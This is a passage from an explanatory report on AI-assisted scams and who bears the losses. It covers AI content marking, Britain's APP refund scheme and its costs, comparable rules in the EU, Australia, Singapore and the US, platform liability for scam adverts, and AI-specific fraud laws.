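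AI companies can also mark what their models produce. One method attaches a signed record to the file stating which software made it. Another method, watermarking, alters the sound or picture in a pattern too faint for people to notice but that a detector can find. A screenshot loses the signed record, and heavy compression can damage the watermark. The EU's AI Act has required providers to make synthetic output detectable since August 2026, with extra time for systems already on the market.

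Marks that identify AI-generated content are probably most useful to platforms, which could scan each advert as it arrives and look harder at any that show a synthetic celebrity recommending an investment. They are less useful on phone calls, where nobody is running a detector. A missing mark doesn't prove that content is genuine, because criminals can use software that doesn't add one. If people came to treat unmarked video as genuine, marking could even help fraudsters.

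### How British victims get their money back

Since October 2024, British banks and other payment firms have had to repay most customers who are tricked into sending money. If a woman sends £10,000 to a fraudster posing as a builder, her bank may hold back up to £100, unless she counts as vulnerable. She receives at least £9,900, and the fraudster's bank pays half of the refund. The firms needn't repay more than £85,000 per claim. According to Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*, the regulator first planned a limit of £415,000 and lowered it after parts of the banking industry raised concerns. Frontier Economics found that the lower limit still covers more than 95 per cent of the money in eligible claims.

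The rules protect individuals, very small businesses and small charities, and cover only payments between British accounts. A British company that lost money as Fideuram did would get nothing under them.

Repayment rates vary with what the publisher counts. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that victims got back 88 per cent of the money in eligible claims, or £316 million, in the scheme's first 18 months. According to UK Finance, victims got back 61 per cent of all APP losses in 2025, a total that includes losses by larger firms and on payments abroad. Frontier estimates that 65 per cent of losses were repaid, up from 54 per cent before the scheme. It also found that rates at individual payment firms ranged from 21 to 94 per cent, partly because the firms record claims differently.

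Frontier also found that the banks' total refund bill hardly changed. For every £100 that criminals took before the scheme, they now take about £79. Banks used to repay £54 of the £100, and now repay 65 per cent of the £79, or about £51. The banks spend an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration, but losses have fallen by £73 million, which leaves a net gain of £17 million to £29 million.

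The gain is less certain once Frontier allows for what its main figures leave out. It adds £18 million for scams that victims haven't yet reported, then subtracts up to £39 million in case the growth in scam payments abroad is fraud that the rules pushed out of Britain. The result lies between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. Frontier thinks the true figure is higher, because AI and online shopping would probably have increased fraud without the scheme. That is reasonable, but Frontier can't estimate the size of this effect.

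The £100 that banks may deduct from a refund could matter more as AI makes small thefts profitable. If a criminal takes £50 and the bank applies the full deduction, the victim gets nothing back and has little reason to report the theft, and the bank saves nothing by preventing it.

### Do refunds make customers careless?

Some people predicted that customers would take less care once they knew a bank would cover their losses, an effect called moral hazard. The regulator sees no sign of this, noting that firms rejected only 3 per cent of claims because the customer had been careless. That figure is weak evidence because it includes only cases where a bank managed to prove carelessness, and banks told Frontier that the standard is hard to use even when they doubt the customer.

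A January 2025 survey that Frontier cites is more persuasive. Only 24 per cent of consumers had heard of the policy, and the rest can't have become less careful because of it. More people will hear of it over time, though.

If refunds make customers careless, the effect would probably appear first in purchase scams. A shopper who pays a stranger for a suspiciously cheap phone knows there is some risk, whereas someone sending money to a supposed fiancé usually doesn't. Purchase and advance-fee scams did account for most of the rise in scam payments in spring and summer 2025. But that could equally be because fake listings became cheaper to produce, or because criminals asked for several small payments instead of one large one. Researchers could test this by comparing customers of banks with very different repayment rates. If refunds cause carelessness, purchase scams should have grown faster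 at the banks that refund more.

Customers might also invent scams to claim refunds. Firms rejected 0.5 per cent of claims by value for this reason, though a few suspect there are more false claims than they can prove.

### Who pays in other countries

Existing EU law treats a payment that a thief makes differently from one that a deceived customer makes. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-70/25* (2026) concerned a Polish woman who was selling something online. She followed a false link and typed in her bank login, and a thief took about €700. Her bank refused a refund, arguing that she had been grossly negligent. The court ruled that a bank must refund such a payment immediately, and can then try to recover the money from the customer if it can prove gross negligence. If the thief had persuaded her to send the €700 herself, she would not have had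 this right to a refund.

A new EU regulation would move that line a little. The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) explains that banks would have to refund consumers deceived by somebody posing as their own bank, provided the victim promptly told the bank and reported the fraud to the police. Victims who paid somebody posing as a grandson, police officer or investment adviser would get nothing under this rule. In Britain, scams that impersonate banks or the police caused just under 10 per cent of APP losses in 2025, so a similar rule would cover only a small part of those losses.

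*Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that national governments approved the text by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October. A parliamentary committee approved it on 1 December, and the final vote is due on 14 December. Arthur Cox's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published* reports that the rules will apply 21 months after they enter into force, so victims will probably have to wait until late 2028 for them. The negotiators also agreed that a platform must compensate banks for refunds if it knew about fraudulent content and failed to remove it.

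The Australian Treasury (2026) announced in May that the Scams Prevention Framework would cover banks, phone companies and digital platforms. From 31 March 2027 they must take steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams, and victims can seek compensation from a company that failed to. Baker McKenzie's *Australia scams prevention draft code and rules released* (2026) reports a proposal for automatic compensation on losses under A$3,000, presumably because investigating who was at fault would cost more than paying. Britain's rules instead let banks deduct the largest share from the smallest claims. Australian banks can already face penalties under older law. Financier Worldwide's *Australia’s world-leading scams prevention framework is nearing implementation* mentions one bank that must pay A$35 million for failing to prevent scams.

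Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 2024, assigns losses in a fixed order. If the bank neglected a listed duty, such as alerting the customer to outgoing payments, it bears the loss. If the bank met its duties but the phone company failed to filter out a text with a known malicious link, the phone company pays. If both met their duties, the victim bears the loss. The framework covers only phishing, in which a criminal obtains login details through a fake website and makes the payment. It leaves out transfers victims make themselves, which are the great majority of scam transfers in Singapore.

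American federal law also mainly covers unauthorised payments. Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, a customer who quickly reports a stolen card or password loses at most $50. The Act doesn't require a refund when the customer made the transfer, even if a fraudster deceived them into it. Since 2023, Zelle, the banks' instant payment service, has required its member banks to refund some victims of impostors. PYMNTS's *Banks Gain New Fraud Tools as House Panel Advances Payments Bills* (2026) reports that a House of Representatives committee approved bills in June to give banks more flexibility against payment fraud, after a dispute over whether federal standards should replace state ones.

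| | Who pays if the customer sent the money | Can platforms or phone companies have to pay? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Both banks, up to £85,000 | No | In force; review under way |
| EU, new rules | The bank, but only if the criminal posed as it | Platforms that ignored a warning | Final vote due on 14 December |
| Australia | Any covered company that failed in its duties | Yes | Most duties start on 31 March 2027 |
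| Singapore | The victim | Phone companies, for phishing only | In force |
| United States | Usually the victim | No | Bills in Congress |

### Should platforms share the bill?

British banks argue that they pay for crimes that start on other companies' services. Ruth Ray of UK Finance told reporters that platforms were "financially benefiting from fraudulent advertising" and should help fund joint work against fraud, according to Computer Weekly's *UK Finance ‘shocked but not surprised’ by rise in fraud*. Banks and platforms have shared some data since 2025, but only voluntarily.

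Reuters reported in November 2025 that Meta had internally projected earning about 10 per cent of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, from adverts for scams and banned goods. Meta called the estimate rough and too broad, and said it had removed more than 134 million scam adverts in 2025. Without knowing how many it missed, nobody can tell how well its screening works.

If the Commission's finding stands, Meta could face a fine of up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover. On 2025 revenue of about $200 billion, the maximum would be about $12 billion, less than the disputed estimate for a single year of such adverts.

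The British refund scheme offers some evidence that liability changes behaviour. Frontier found that the five firms whose accounts received the most scam money, relative to their total payments, cut that rate by between 52 and 94 per cent. The five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23 per cent. Some of the worst firms would have improved anyway, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that having to refund victims contributed. Platforms might respond to liability in the same way.

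A platform has less evidence than a bank, though. It can't see the payment, and the conversation may have moved to another company's messaging app weeks earlier. It would be difficult to prove months later that a particular advert caused a loss. UK Finance says its figures on where fraud begins aren't definitive, since victims don't always know, and it does no quality checks on them. If platforms had to pay according to those figures, they could reasonably dispute them.

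The case for making platforms pay is clearest for paid adverts, because the platform chose to sell the space, took the money and could have checked the buyer. The EU is more cautious and makes a platform pay only if it ignores a warning. A gang that replaces its adverts every few hours may be gone before anyone sends a warning. Australia avoids that problem by judging platforms on whether they took reasonable steps beforehand, but courts and regulators will have to decide what counts as reasonable.

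### Do laws about AI add anything?

Taking money by deception is a crime with or without AI, so an AI-specific law has to do more than ban fraud. In February 2024 the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on automated calls. Callers who use them therefore generally need the recipient's consent, and a person who receives an illegal call can sue for $500 or more.

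This helps a little, because a prosecutor or recipient doesn't have to show that the call deceived anyone or that anyone lost money. But the law already covered "artificial or prerecorded" voices, so the ruling mostly rejected an argument that callers might have tried. In 2025 the US Supreme Court held that lower courts don't have to follow the FCC's interpretation of that law in civil cases.

After the Biden calls, the FCC fined Steve Kramer, the consultant who commissioned them, $6 million for displaying a false number, under a law passed long before voice cloning was common. Investigators could identify Kramer, but most fraud gangs are abroad and anonymous, and a new offence doesn't make them easier to find.

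Italy's longer sentences for insidious use of AI have the same weakness. A 2024 proposal from the US Federal Trade Commission would have gone further by making companies liable for supplying tools, including AI, if they knew or had reason to know that a customer would use them for illegal impersonation. It would have applied to companies that can be found and have money to lose, and given voice-cloning firms a financial reason to require more from customers than a ticked box.
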